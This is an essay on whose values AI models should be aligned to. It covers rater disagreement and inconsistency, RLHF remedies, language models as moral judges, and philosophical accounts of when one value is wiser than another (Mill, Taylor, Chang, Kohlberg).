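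The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. Written principles can therefore change a model's behaviour without changing who rates its responses. They can also reflect the views of whoever writes or approves them, so replacing raters with principles doesn't settle whose views count.

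OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide that compared their views with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. People largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. But two people can accept the same principle and still disagree about a particular reply. OpenAI has also released CoVal, a dataset in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked responses and wrote down what a good response should do or avoid. Researchers could use it to check whether people who write similar criteria also rank responses alike.

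### Raters who change their own answers

Many people give different answers to the same moral question on different days, though this section has so far treated raters' views as fixed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they stood to gain and how much they used to drink.

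Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to five sessions, over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details in a new order so that people would not recognise them. The researchers analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, participants changed their answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient.

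This inconsistency limits how well any two raters can agree. If two people hold the same view but each departs from it 20% of the time, they will give the same answer only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If both answers are equally common across the questions, kappa is only 0.36.

Inconsistent raters are also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained simple models to predict each participant's choices, and the error rate was 5–16% higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. The models became less accurate over time for unstable participants, so a developer who collects judgments only once may end up with a model of what people used to think.

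Random slips partly cancel out when a developer pools many raters, but real changes of mind are harder to deal with. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants seemed to be answering partly at random, while others came to rely on fewer details. If someone stops considering a patient's past drinking, we can't tell from their choices alone whether they decided it was irrelevant or just got tired of reading eight details 60 times. If they decided it was irrelevant, they may have become wiser by Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, because they no longer need a consideration they used to rely on.

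Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a rater's earlier preference, the later one, an average or something else when the two differ. A developer who believes that people become wiser over time has some reason to prefer the later answer, unless the rater was merely bored. Asking raters why they changed their answer, and whether they consider the change an improvement, would help to distinguish greater wisdom from boredom. It would also take longer, and people may invent a good reason for a careless answer.

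### What each remedy costs

The worked example shows what some of the common remedies would do. The last column gives the share of replies based on curiosity, with an evenly split starting model in every case:

| Approach | Penalty weight | Replies based on curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all raters | 0.1 | More than 99.9% |
| Give both groups equal weight | 0.1 | 88% |
| Train a model on the majority only | 0.1 | Almost 100% |
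| Train a model on the minority only | 0.1 | Almost 0% |
| Match the spread of raters' choices | 1 | 69% |

Balancing the sample of raters, the most familiar remedy, doesn't protect a minority by itself. The 70% and 30% in the example could already match the population exactly. Giving the two groups equal weight helps only a little, because the raters who favour curiosity are more consistent, so curiosity is still chosen in 55% of the comparisons.

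A balanced sample of raters is also expensive. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. Only 2,215 of them belong to the subsets that are balanced by age, sex and ethnicity. Ali and colleagues aimed for a balanced sample but still ended up with too few conservatives and older adults. Some raters also differ from the public in ways that quotas don't correct. OpenAI reports in its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* that some teams found people recruited online to be more optimistic about AI, and optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave.

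Training a separate model for each group would preserve the minority's view, but it would divide the data and require the developer to know each user's group. It would also treat each group as if its members agreed, which they did not in Ali and colleagues' experiment. A conservative who favours curiosity could receive a model that always recommends discipline. The Meaning Alignment Institute wanted a single model partly to avoid having many models with different values. Even so, Klingefjord and colleagues accept that separate models may be necessary where people's judgments form a cycle and no value ranks highest.

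A third remedy is to keep the spread of people's answers, which developers can do at two points, with different effects. Ali and colleagues kept it in the training data by using every rating instead of one verdict per response. This cut toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and 0.039 for using only responses on which all raters agreed. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, since raters agreed fully on only about 15% of responses. But averaging the ratings, which leaves one verdict per response as a majority vote does, did nearly as well (0.229). Once a developer has collected the ratings, keeping them all adds no cost, but it still produces a single model that may nearly always give the same answer.

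*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* instead proposes a way to keep the spread of raters' choices in the model's output. The method changes the penalty so that the model gives each answer about as often as the reward model predicts raters would choose it. In the example, this has the same effect as a penalty weight of 1, and the model recommends discipline 31% of the time. Some of that 31% reflects inconsistency rather than disagreement, because nearly a quarter of the votes for discipline came from raters who usually favour curiosity. The method is meant only for questions without a single correct answer, so somebody has to decide which questions those are.

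Keeping the spread of raters' judgments fits badly with the purpose of asking which value is wiser. Developers ask so that they can favour that value, but a model that matches the spread would give some parents the advice that most raters considered less wise. Which advice a parent received would also depend on chance rather than on the child. A reply that combines curiosity and discipline might suit more people, but raters can choose it only if it is one of the options.

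## Can a language model stand in for the human judges?

A language model can probably stand in for human judges where people already agree, but it is a poor substitute where they disagree, which is where a developer most needs to know what people think. Models tend to give the same verdict repeatedly on dilemmas that divide people. They also write about morality in a style that people and other models rate highly, so a high rating may reflect the style rather than mature judgment.

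Developers have a strong reason to try using a language model, because the 500 people in the 2023 experiment had time to judge only a few of the possible pairs of values, while a model could judge them all in an afternoon. Smart and colleagues note that researchers are already replacing human annotators with synthetic data and models that act as judges.

### A contest with a model as referee

GPT-4 wrote the stories in the 2023 experiment, but people voted on them. In a later project called wise-ai, the Meaning Alignment Institute had a model do the voting too. The software's "battle" command compares two ways of responding to moral situations, and a model decides which response is wiser.

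The project also includes a prototype "wise AI", a series of instructions for GPT-4. The model lists what matters morally in a situation, then checks whether its policies cover those things and revises them if necessary before replying. In the homework case, it might identify the possibility that the boy is learning something at the computer and add a policy of asking about his interests.

The institute reports that this produced "a significantly wiser chatbot" but gives no figures. Such a result is also hard to interpret. In *What are human values*, Klingefjord and colleagues had thought that letting a model judge its own answers by a vague word such as "wise" could work, but that nobody would know which values the model was using, or whether its training data had biased them.

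The synthetic moral graph would have gone further by using a model to supply the data that people had supplied in 2023. In its funding proposal, the Meaning Alignment Institute promised a dataset, an open-source model and an academic paper within four to six months. It released the model, WiseLLama-8B, and its training conversations. The institute says no paper accompanies the model, and no synthetic moral graph appears to be public as of December 2026.

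In December 2024 the Meaning Alignment Institute reported that 78 crowd workers had found the model's replies more interesting and novel, but it called its findings "by no means conclusive evidence". The workers judged only the replies, so their answers don't show whether the values behind them were wiser.

### Predicting people or judging for them

A developer could want a model to predict how people would vote, or to work out for itself which value is wiser. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, defines the prediction task as estimating

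P(j | q, π)

which is the probability that a member of population π gives judgment j on question q. For example, a model might predict that 80% of Americans would say the parent who moved from discipline to curiosity became wiser. Applying moral norms to a case is a separate task, and the paper argues that researchers often test one and draw conclusions about the other.

Researchers can check a model's prediction of which value people will call wiser by asking people, but that doesn't show whether the model's own judgment is right, because when the model and most people disagree, either could be wrong.

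### Models and people on 1,618 dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* directly tests whether models can predict human verdicts. Its dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The forum is probably in the models' training data, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as coming from the forum. Each remaining dilemma had an average of 32 human verdicts. The researchers asked ten models for the same number of verdicts, then compared the share of human and model verdicts that called the conduct acceptable.

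OpenAI's models differed from the human judges by 25 percentage points on average, and Anthropic's Claude models by 28. A panel that mixed the models did best, at 22. The models matched the judges well when at least 90% of the judges agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap grew to about 30 points for the panel and 34 for OpenAI's models. Even the best models often repeated a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

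Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a judge who always sides with the majority will be off by 5 points when 95% of people agree and by 45 points when 55% do. The models did better than that on divided dilemmas. But chance alone would make two separate groups of 32 people differ by only about 10 points on an evenly split dilemma, so the models still matched the human judges much less closely than a second group of people would.

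Someone building a moral graph needs to know the majority's answer for each pair of values, and also which pairs to leave out because people disagree. A model that gives the same verdict every time would show no disagreement on any pair, so the graph would have arrows even where people are evenly split.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. The researchers used software to sort the values mentioned in each explanation into 60 categories. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The software may recognise a model's stock phrases more easily than a Reddit user's slang, which would exaggerate the difference. Still, a model that mentions autonomy this often may not be neutral when judging the woman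 in Taipei who chose a job over caring for her parents.

The researchers improved the match by 64.3% by giving models sets of values drawn at random from those that people tend to mention on each topic. That could make a small amount of human data more useful, but someone would still have to collect the data, and from a broader group than Reddit users who judge strangers.

### The user's job and language

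A judge's verdict on a value should not depend on who is asking. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) used 12,000 conversations with two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to test whether their moral ratings depend on the user's job. The user mentioned having one of 20 jobs, discussed ordinary work without expressing any moral opinion, and then asked how wrong an act was, from 0 to 100.

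Gemini gave killing an average rating of 99.5, which varied little with the user's job. But its average rating for breaking the law varied by 21.7 points depending on the user's job, and GPT-4.1-mini's varied by 36.2. GPT-4.1-mini rated lawbreaking more harshly when talking to a debt collector than to a community organiser. Its largest gap between jobs, 36.8 points, was for depriving someone of pleasure.

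The experiment has no unbiased rating to compare the others against, because the models guessed at a profession even when the researchers used a generic introduction. The two models are also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may behave differently. A developer could test any model judge by repeating each question with different users and setting aside the pairs of values on which the verdict changes.

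Asking a model in another language doesn't reproduce the judgments of people in another country either. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's moral judgments in several languages with international surveys. The model's judgments varied by language but didn't preserve the differences between countries. Asking a model in Chinese about the woman in Taipei is therefore no substitute for asking people there.

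### GPT-4 takes the Defining Issues Test

Even if models can't reliably predict divided opinion, they might be mature enough to make the judgment themselves. Researchers have looked for evidence of this maturity using the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which gives higher scores to respondents who prioritize postconventional considerations.

*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models on five of the original dilemmas and four new ones that could not have been in their training data. In one of the new dilemmas, a software engineer must choose between fixing a bug that threatens users' privacy and officiating at his best friend's wedding. GPT-3 scored no better than chance, while GPT-4 scored about as high as typical graduate students.

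Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, repeated the test in six languages. They published GPT-4's score for every dilemma, so we can average the old and new ones separately:

| Language | Five published dilemmas | Four new dilemmas | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.6 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| Spanish | 49.8 | 59.5 | 54.1 |
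| Russian | 48.2 | 59.6 | 53.3 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 56.1 | 49.4 |
| Swahili | 42.9 | 53.0 | 47.4 |
| Hindi | 35.2 | 51.4 | 42.4 |

Familiarity with the published dilemmas may have helped GPT-4 in English. It scored the same on the published and new dilemmas in English, but about 10 to 16 points higher on the new ones in every other language. Two weaker models, ChatGPT and Llama 2, scored about 20 points higher on the new dilemmas even in English. The new dilemmas therefore seem easier to score well on, and GPT-4 did unusually well on the published ones in English, the language in which psychologists have written most about them.

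Other explanations are possible. GPT-4 may have handled harder dilemmas better in its strongest language, and a dilemma about Vietnam War protests may lose some of its meaning in Hindi. Nine dilemmas are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Few results are available for newer models, and no DIT scores appear to be public for the strongest models of late 2026. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length before answering, scored only 35 on the DIT in English and 29 in Chinese. The conservative Baptists in Minneapolis–St Paul averaged 32 on the same test.

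### Mature reasoning or an educated style?

DeepSeek-R1 looks far more mature when it writes its own answers than when it picks considerations from a list. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 13 models respond to six dilemmas, including Heinz's, and used three language models to assign each response to one of Kohlberg's stages. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.33 out of 6. People, by contrast, usually do better on the DIT than in interviews. A model that writes at stage 5 but doesn't pick stage 5 considerations from a list may have learned the wording of stage 5 arguments better than it has learned which considerations to prioritize.

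Across all 13 models, the judges placed 86% of responses at stages 5 and 6, compared with a rough estimate of 20% for people. Models that wrote denser, more complex prose tended to score higher (correlations of 0.61 and 0.55). Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally precedes it, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

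Their evidence for that is mixed. Some models gave high-stage reasons for actions that the researchers associated with lower stages, but in Kohlberg's theory reasons at any stage can support either action. The models also scored at nearly the same stage on every dilemma. The researchers interpret this as rigidity, but someone who consistently reasons from principles would also score this way.

The scoring is a bigger problem because no human checked the stages, and the three judges (GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and a Llama model) came from the same families as several of the models they judged. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may give higher scores to familiar phrases. They point out that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers train models to express, so training and scoring may reward the same thing.

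*Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* gives another reason to doubt the scores. Endo trained models from three families to reach a higher stage, using 50 dilemmas with answers written to represent stage 6. Stated reasoning improved in all three families, but conduct clearly improved in only one.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) gives an example of a model misjudging a familiar-sounding sentence. On a scale where positive numbers mean morally good, people gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When the researchers changed the ending to "before buying food for their children", the average fell to −0.32 and people disagreed more. The model's rating rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81, and varied even less than before. It seems to have responded to the praiseworthy opening without accounting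 for the children going without food.

### People like models' moral advice

The style also impresses people. In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults moral explanations written by GPT-4 and by people, without saying which was which. They rated GPT-4's higher on nearly every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans considered advice from GPT-4o slightly more moral and thoughtful than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Kasat and colleagues cite a similar result by Basile Garcia, Crystal Qian and Stefano Palminteri, whose raters were also only modestly better than chance at telling which answers came from AI.

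These ratings show that models can write moral advice people like, but not that the models' judgments are better, since readers may be rewarding clear, patient prose. Researchers could test this by having a model rewrite the human advice in its own style while keeping the recommendation and reasons the same. If readers then no longer preferred the models' advice, style would explain most of the original preference.

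The results also strengthen the suspicion that people in the 2023 experiment accepted some value transitions because GPT-4 described them well.

### When one model proposes, argues and grades

In a fully synthetic moral graph, one model could generate the claim that curiosity is wiser than discipline, write the story that supports it, and then rate whether the person in the story became wiser. Any bias in the model would affect all three steps, so a favorable rating adds little evidence for the claim.

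Suppose people are evenly split on a set of transitions between personal autonomy and duty to family, but the model favours autonomy 95% of the time. If the model proposes a direction for each pair and later grades it independently, its two judgments will match on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the pairs. The graph would look highly consistent even though people had no shared view. The figure would probably be higher if the model reread its own persuasive story before grading.

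Adding a model from another company helps only a little, because models learn from similar text. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, the best single models had an average error of 25 points, and mixing ten models from six families reduced it only to 22. The Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that checking moral reasoning is easier than producing it, so that a weaker model could check a stronger one. That may work for a plain mistake, such as overlooking the hungry children, but a checker that shares the stronger model's leaning towards autonomy won't flag that leaning as a mistake.

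The institute also mentions researcher Joel Lehman's suggestion to put a wise AI into the video game *The Sims* and see whether characters who consult it do better over time. The model would no longer grade itself, but the results would depend on what the game's designers chose to count as doing better.

A more convincing check would use human votes the model has never seen. Researchers could collect 200 value transitions from people's own lives, have human writers describe each one in both directions, and get 20 votes on every version before running the model. That would take 8,000 votes, about five times as many as the 2023 experiment could have produced.

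They should then report the results separately for pairs on which people agreed and pairs on which they split. Where people agreed, a good judge would approve the direction most of them approved and reject the reverse. Where people split, it should predict the split instead of confidently choosing a side. If a model passed, a developer could let it judge the remaining pairs while people kept voting on a random sample to catch its errors.

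## If people agree, is the value really wiser?

Agreement is evidence that a value is wiser only if the people who agree can tell which values are wiser. Large majorities once accepted slavery, and raters may agree because they grew up with the same assumptions or read the same appealing story. Philosophers have suggested asking people who have tried both alternatives, or asking whether the change from one to the other corrected a mistake. Both tests work fairly well for ruling out crude values, but neither settles a dispute between two good ones.

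In the moral graph experiment, Klingefjord and colleagues define when a person *considers* one value wiser than another, not when it is wiser. If 18 of 20 people vote for curiosity over discipline, we know only that those 18 consider curiosity wiser. To conclude that curiosity is wiser, a developer also has to assume that these people probably wouldn't have agreed if it weren't.

Suppose voters agree that a new value is wiser 90% of the time when it really is, but also 60% of the time when it isn't, because good stories persuade them. A developer who began with even odds should be only 60% confident that the value is wiser after seeing them agree (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). If voters agreed only 10% of the time when the value wasn't wiser, the developer could be 90% confident.

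### Asking people who have tried both

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill asks how one pleasure can be better than another and not just larger. He answers that the better pleasure is the one that "all or almost all who have experience of both" clearly prefer. If they disagree, the majority decides. The preference of a fool who would rather be a fool than Socrates doesn't count, because he knows only his own side of the question.

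Mill defends the test by pointing out that we have nothing better even for simpler questions. To find out which of two pains is sharper, we can only ask people who have felt both.

The test would disqualify many raters if it were applied to values. Someone who has lived only by discipline, or has never needed it, couldn't vote on whether curiosity is wiser. The 2023 experiment did not require participants to have lived by both of the values they judged.

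Mill offered his test only for deciding which way of living people find more satisfying, "apart from its moral attributes and from its consequences". Using it to decide which value is wiser goes beyond that. For example, whether a father should teach his son discipline depends heavily on the consequences for the son, and the father's own satisfaction is weak evidence of those.

The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, objects that even a well-informed preference is the wrong kind of evidence that a value is wiser. Someone who stops wanting ice cream after lunch has lost nothing, but someone who stops caring about other people's pain has become brutish. We think we should care about their pain whether or not we do. A smoker may be unable to help wanting a cigarette, but it doesn't follow that he ought to smoke, even if everyone who had tried both smoking and abstaining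 wanted one.

### How a change can correct a mistake

Taylor thinks we can sometimes recognise an improvement without an outside standard, by looking at how a person got from one view to the other. He gives the example of Pete, who screamed at his parents, was arrogant towards his younger siblings and felt that his family was cheating him. Pete believed, without ever putting it into words, that they owed him more because he was the eldest. When he noticed this belief, he couldn't accept it, because he would never have agreed that eldest children deserve more. He now thinks he treated his family badly.

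Pete's old view depended on a belief that survived only because he hadn't examined it. We usually call a change an improvement because we already know that the new view is better. Pete can instead tell that his new view is better from the mistake he corrected to reach it, so he can trust it without first working out a theory of what siblings owe each other. In other cases, the mistake could be a contradiction or a failure to notice something relevant.

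Taylor, following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, adds that when a change is a real gain, we can tell a convincing story about it as learning, but no equally convincing story about its reverse. It is hard to imagine Pete calmly discovering that he deserves more for having been born first. A reversed-story test would check for this difference. Klingefjord and colleagues took their idea of a gain in wisdom partly from Taylor, and they say this means they don't need an ultimate rule for ranking values. But without comparing stories in both directions, they have only half of the evidence required for his argument.

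Taylor's argument also doesn't support an overall ranking of values. It shows people who hold the old value that the new one is better. It has no implications for people who hold some third value, and the new value may itself turn out to be mistaken. A single arrow in a moral graph represents this kind of limited comparison. PageRank then combines the arrows into an overall order, but Taylor gives no reason to think that such an order exists.

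People can also correct a mistake without giving up the value. The narrator who moved from discipline to curiosity had overlooked that people can work hard at something without forcing themselves. A music student could realize the same thing and still practise her scales every morning because she believes in discipline. Her mistake was in how she held the value, so correcting it doesn't show that curiosity is wiser.

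### One joins the church and the other leaves

Suppose Anna joins a church at 30 and her brother Mark leaves it at the same age. Anna says she used to take credit for everything in her life and now sees how much other people gave her. Mark says he used to help people because he was afraid of hell and now helps them because they need it. Both have lived with and without the faith, so both qualify as judges under Mill's test. Both also describe correcting a mistake, so Taylor's test seems to favour both joining and leaving.

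Polling people who have held both values doesn't help much in deciding which is wiser. Most of them now hold the value they moved to, and they usually approve of the move. If 300 people in a town have joined the church and 200 have left it, 60% of those who have lived both ways will probably favour joining. If the numbers are reversed a generation later, 60% will probably favour leaving, though neither way of life has changed. The result mostly reflects which way people have been moving. Asking bystanders wouldn't help either if they tend to approve of changes towards values they already hold.

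Mill faced a similar difficulty with people who love everything noble when they are young and later become lazy and selfish. He replied that they had lost the capacity for higher pleasures, which he thought was easily lost, before they turned to lower ones, so they never chose between the two. A believer could likewise say that Mark has lost his feeling for prayer. But Mark could answer that Anna has lost her ability to live with doubt, so each could use Mill's reply to disqualify the other.

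The reply would be more useful if researchers could check separately who still appreciates both ways of life. They could ask Anna to describe what matters to someone who has left the faith, and Mark to describe what matters to a believer. People on each side would say whether they recognised themselves in the description of their side, and only judges whose descriptions were recognised would vote. There might be few such judges, and they might still disagree.

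Taylor could reply by examining the mistakes instead of counting witnesses. Mark's fear and Anna's self-satisfaction may both have been real faults. If so, both changes were gains and don't contradict each other, because Mark left a fearful faith and Anna joined a grateful one. We would still have to choose between her gratitude and his concern for people in need, and neither of them describes comparing those two.

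For harder cases, he suggests asking whether one view can explain the other's difficulties. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing keeps moving unless something moves it, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon. Galileo's theory explained both the flight and why the Aristotelians had struggled with it. Anna and Mark are more evenly matched, since she can say that he had only known a frightening God and he can say that she was lonely.

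Their dispute may also depend on facts. Taylor discusses the gruesome public executions of the eighteenth century. People already thought pain was bad, but they believed that a horrible punishment undid the evil of a horrible crime and restored the order of the universe. Once people gave up that belief, they had much less reason to accept the pain. Whether Anna or Mark is wiser may similarly depend on whether God exists, and asking raters about wisdom can't settle that. Taylor accepts that reason may be unable to settle some disputes, especially between very different cultures, but he thinks people should try reasoning before they conclude that it can't.

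### When neither value is wiser

Perhaps neither Anna's value nor Mark's is wiser, and yet they are not equally wise. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that "better", "worse" and "equally good" don't cover every way in which two things can compare. She begins with what she calls the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced in the 1970s. One version is about careers:

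1. A certain career as a lawyer is neither better nor worse than a certain career as a philosopher.
2. The same legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than it was without the money.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the career as a philosopher.
4. The two original careers were therefore not equally good, because a small improvement to one of two equally good things would make it the better one.

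Many philosophers conclude that such careers cannot be compared at all. Chang disagrees, using Mozart and Michelangelo as her example. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. If one small change can never make comparable things incomparable, then Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Chang calls two things "on a par" when they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal.

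One objection is that one career may really be better even though we can't tell which. Chang answers with the example of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. You may find that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. Nobody is better placed than you to judge that. This is convincing for drinks, but people are less reliable judges of wisdom. Chang also describes a hiring committee that has studied two philosophers' work very carefully and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She thinks the committee has positive evidence for that conclusion and isn't just uncertain.

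Other philosophers think "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so some comparisons have no definite answer. *Parity and Comparability* challenges the argument about the line of sculptors. Anyone who believes in incomparable things will probably think that comparability ends somewhere along the line, so Chang may be assuming what she needs to prove when she relies on the principle about small changes. These disagreements matter little for someone drawing arrows between values, because neither value is definitely wiser on any of these views.

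If personal autonomy and duty to family are on a par, raters who refuse to rank them are giving the right answer. A split vote alone doesn't prove parity, since half the voters may be mistaken. Researchers could learn more by slightly improving one value. For the woman in Taipei, they might add a line to the card on duty about noticing what her parents would rather do for themselves. A rater who thought the two values equally wise should now choose duty. A rater who thinks the new card is better than the old one, but still won't rank it above autonomy, is behaving as Chang's theory predicts. Uncertainty could produce the same answers, though.

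Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Ruth Chang's view that most AI systems wrongly assume that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview for Oxford's student newspaper, she argues that such systems force an answer where people should make the choice themselves. Reward models have this limitation because they give each reply a single number. Suppose raters consider autonomy and another value on a par but have to pick one, and slightly warmer wording leads 52% to pick autonomy. If the model starts evenly split, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would raise the share of its replies based on autonomy to 69%, giving it a clear preference that none of the raters had.

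Chang wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and present them to people. She told Cherwell that this would require changing the models' basic structure. Developers might achieve some of it more easily by rewarding replies that explain the choice and leave it to the user. Chang thinks people can settle a hard choice by committing themselves to one option, which gives them new reasons to favour it. Anna's commitment may give her, but not Mark, reasons to pray. Both could then be right about how to live, and neither's choice would be evidence of what anyone else should do.

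### Kohlberg's argument for the later stages

Kohlberg did not want the superiority of later moral stages to depend on whether people agreed about it. In *Moral Development, Religious Thinking, and the Question of a Seventh Stage*, Kohlberg and Power insist that philosophers must work out what moral development means before psychologists study it, although the results may lead philosophers to revise the idea. Kohlberg argued that each stage can resolve conflicts that the previous one cannot. For example, rules for a whole society can settle a dispute between two groups whose members are loyal to their own side. The last stage reaches solutions that everyone could accept, whichever person in the dispute they turned out to be.

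Critics reply that this assumes morality is mainly about settling competing claims fairly, which is only one theory of morality. Shawver (1979) objects in a doctoral thesis that Kohlberg took the ideal to be justice as fairness, an idea he associated with the philosopher John Rawls, and overlooked the alternatives. A utilitarian would judge ways of reasoning by how much suffering they prevent, and might prefer a simple rule that people follow reliably to a fine principle they often misapply.

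A standard that puts justice at the top already assumes a moral theory. Kohlberg could use a more neutral standard, that people at later stages draw more distinctions and fit them together better, but it can't show that justice belongs at the top. A code of honour can be as intricate and orderly as a theory of justice without being wise.

Utilitarians, Confucians and followers of Rawls would all deny that fear of punishment is a good moral reason. So the fact that the Dutch and Russian students agreed about the crudest reasons supports the bottom of Kohlberg's scale, but not his theory of justice.

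### Relativists, realists and constructivists

What agreement shows also depends on what makes a value wiser, about which philosophers hold three main views:

| View | What makes a value wiser | If people agree | If people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativism | The standards of a particular group | The value is wiser by that group's standards | Each group may be right by its own standards |
| Realism | Facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks | The value is probably wiser, if the judges are reliable | Someone is wrong, unless the values are on a par |
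| Constructivism | What people would accept after reasoning under fair conditions | The value is wiser if the conditions were fair | The conditions were unfair, or people can reasonably choose either value |

For a relativist, the 2023 vote can show at most which values were wiser by American standards, so it would give a company no reason to overrule users in Taipei. Even in the United States, a relativist has to say whose standards count, because a Texas Baptist's church, party and country may rank the same values differently. Relativists also struggle to say that a society that gave up slavery became wiser, except by its own new standards. According to Taylor, people who think that values are only attitudes must treat agreement as a brute fact, which does not make the shared attitude right.

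A realist would treat raters as measuring instruments. If 21 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 83% of the time, but that falls to about 17% if each has only a 40% chance. Adding raters therefore helps only if they are better than chance, and a realist needs a reason to think they are.

Constructivists care most about how people came to agree. They would want voters to know the relevant facts, hear both sides and feel free to say no. The 2023 experiment fell short of this because GPT-4 argued for only one side.

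### Values that bind whatever raters say

Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (June 2026) that some values should bind AI systems even if most raters reject them. They want developers to train models to be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever a particular population prefers. Above this "floor", as they call it, a model could adapt to its users. On individualism and collectivism, for example, it should present the range of reasonable views, so the floor would not decide whether the woman in Taipei should take the job.

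Kazeev and Phan worry that popular values can be harmful. They cite a UNICEF estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, think parents must use physical punishment to raise a child properly. Raters in such a country might agree that hitting the boy who won't do his homework is wiser than talking to him. Kazeev and Phan don't trust negotiation to solve the problem either, because people who hold bad values may negotiate an agreement that endorses them. They add that people say they want honest AI but reward chatbots for agreeing with them.

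The main reply is that someone still has to choose the floor. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of it comes from within a tradition. But they argue that the values they chose differ from, say, beliefs about gender roles, because researchers can check them against something other than opinion, for example by comparing a model's statements with the facts and its advice with the results. They also argue that people need accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules to achieve almost any goal.

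This answers only part of the objection. Researchers can check whether a model was honest with a dying woman, but they can't use the same method to check whether honesty should outweigh her family's wish to protect her.

The floor may not even rule out advice to hit the boy. Kazeev and Phan note that physical punishment at home is still legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate and honest model would warn the father about the harm to his son's development and mental health. But whether the advice is competent depends on the goal, which could be obedience or the boy's wellbeing, and Kazeev and Phan treat a choice between contested goals as a legitimate trade-off. To exclude the advice, a developer also has to choose to value the boy's wellbeing over his obedience.

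Kazeev and Phan suggest that developers publish the floor with their reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They also describe the floor as what people aspire to when they think carefully about the AI they would want. Researchers could test part of that claim by asking people whether someone who stops flattering friends and starts telling them the truth has become wiser. If most people said no, Kazeev and Phan could still defend honesty as useful, but it would be harder to call it a human aspiration.
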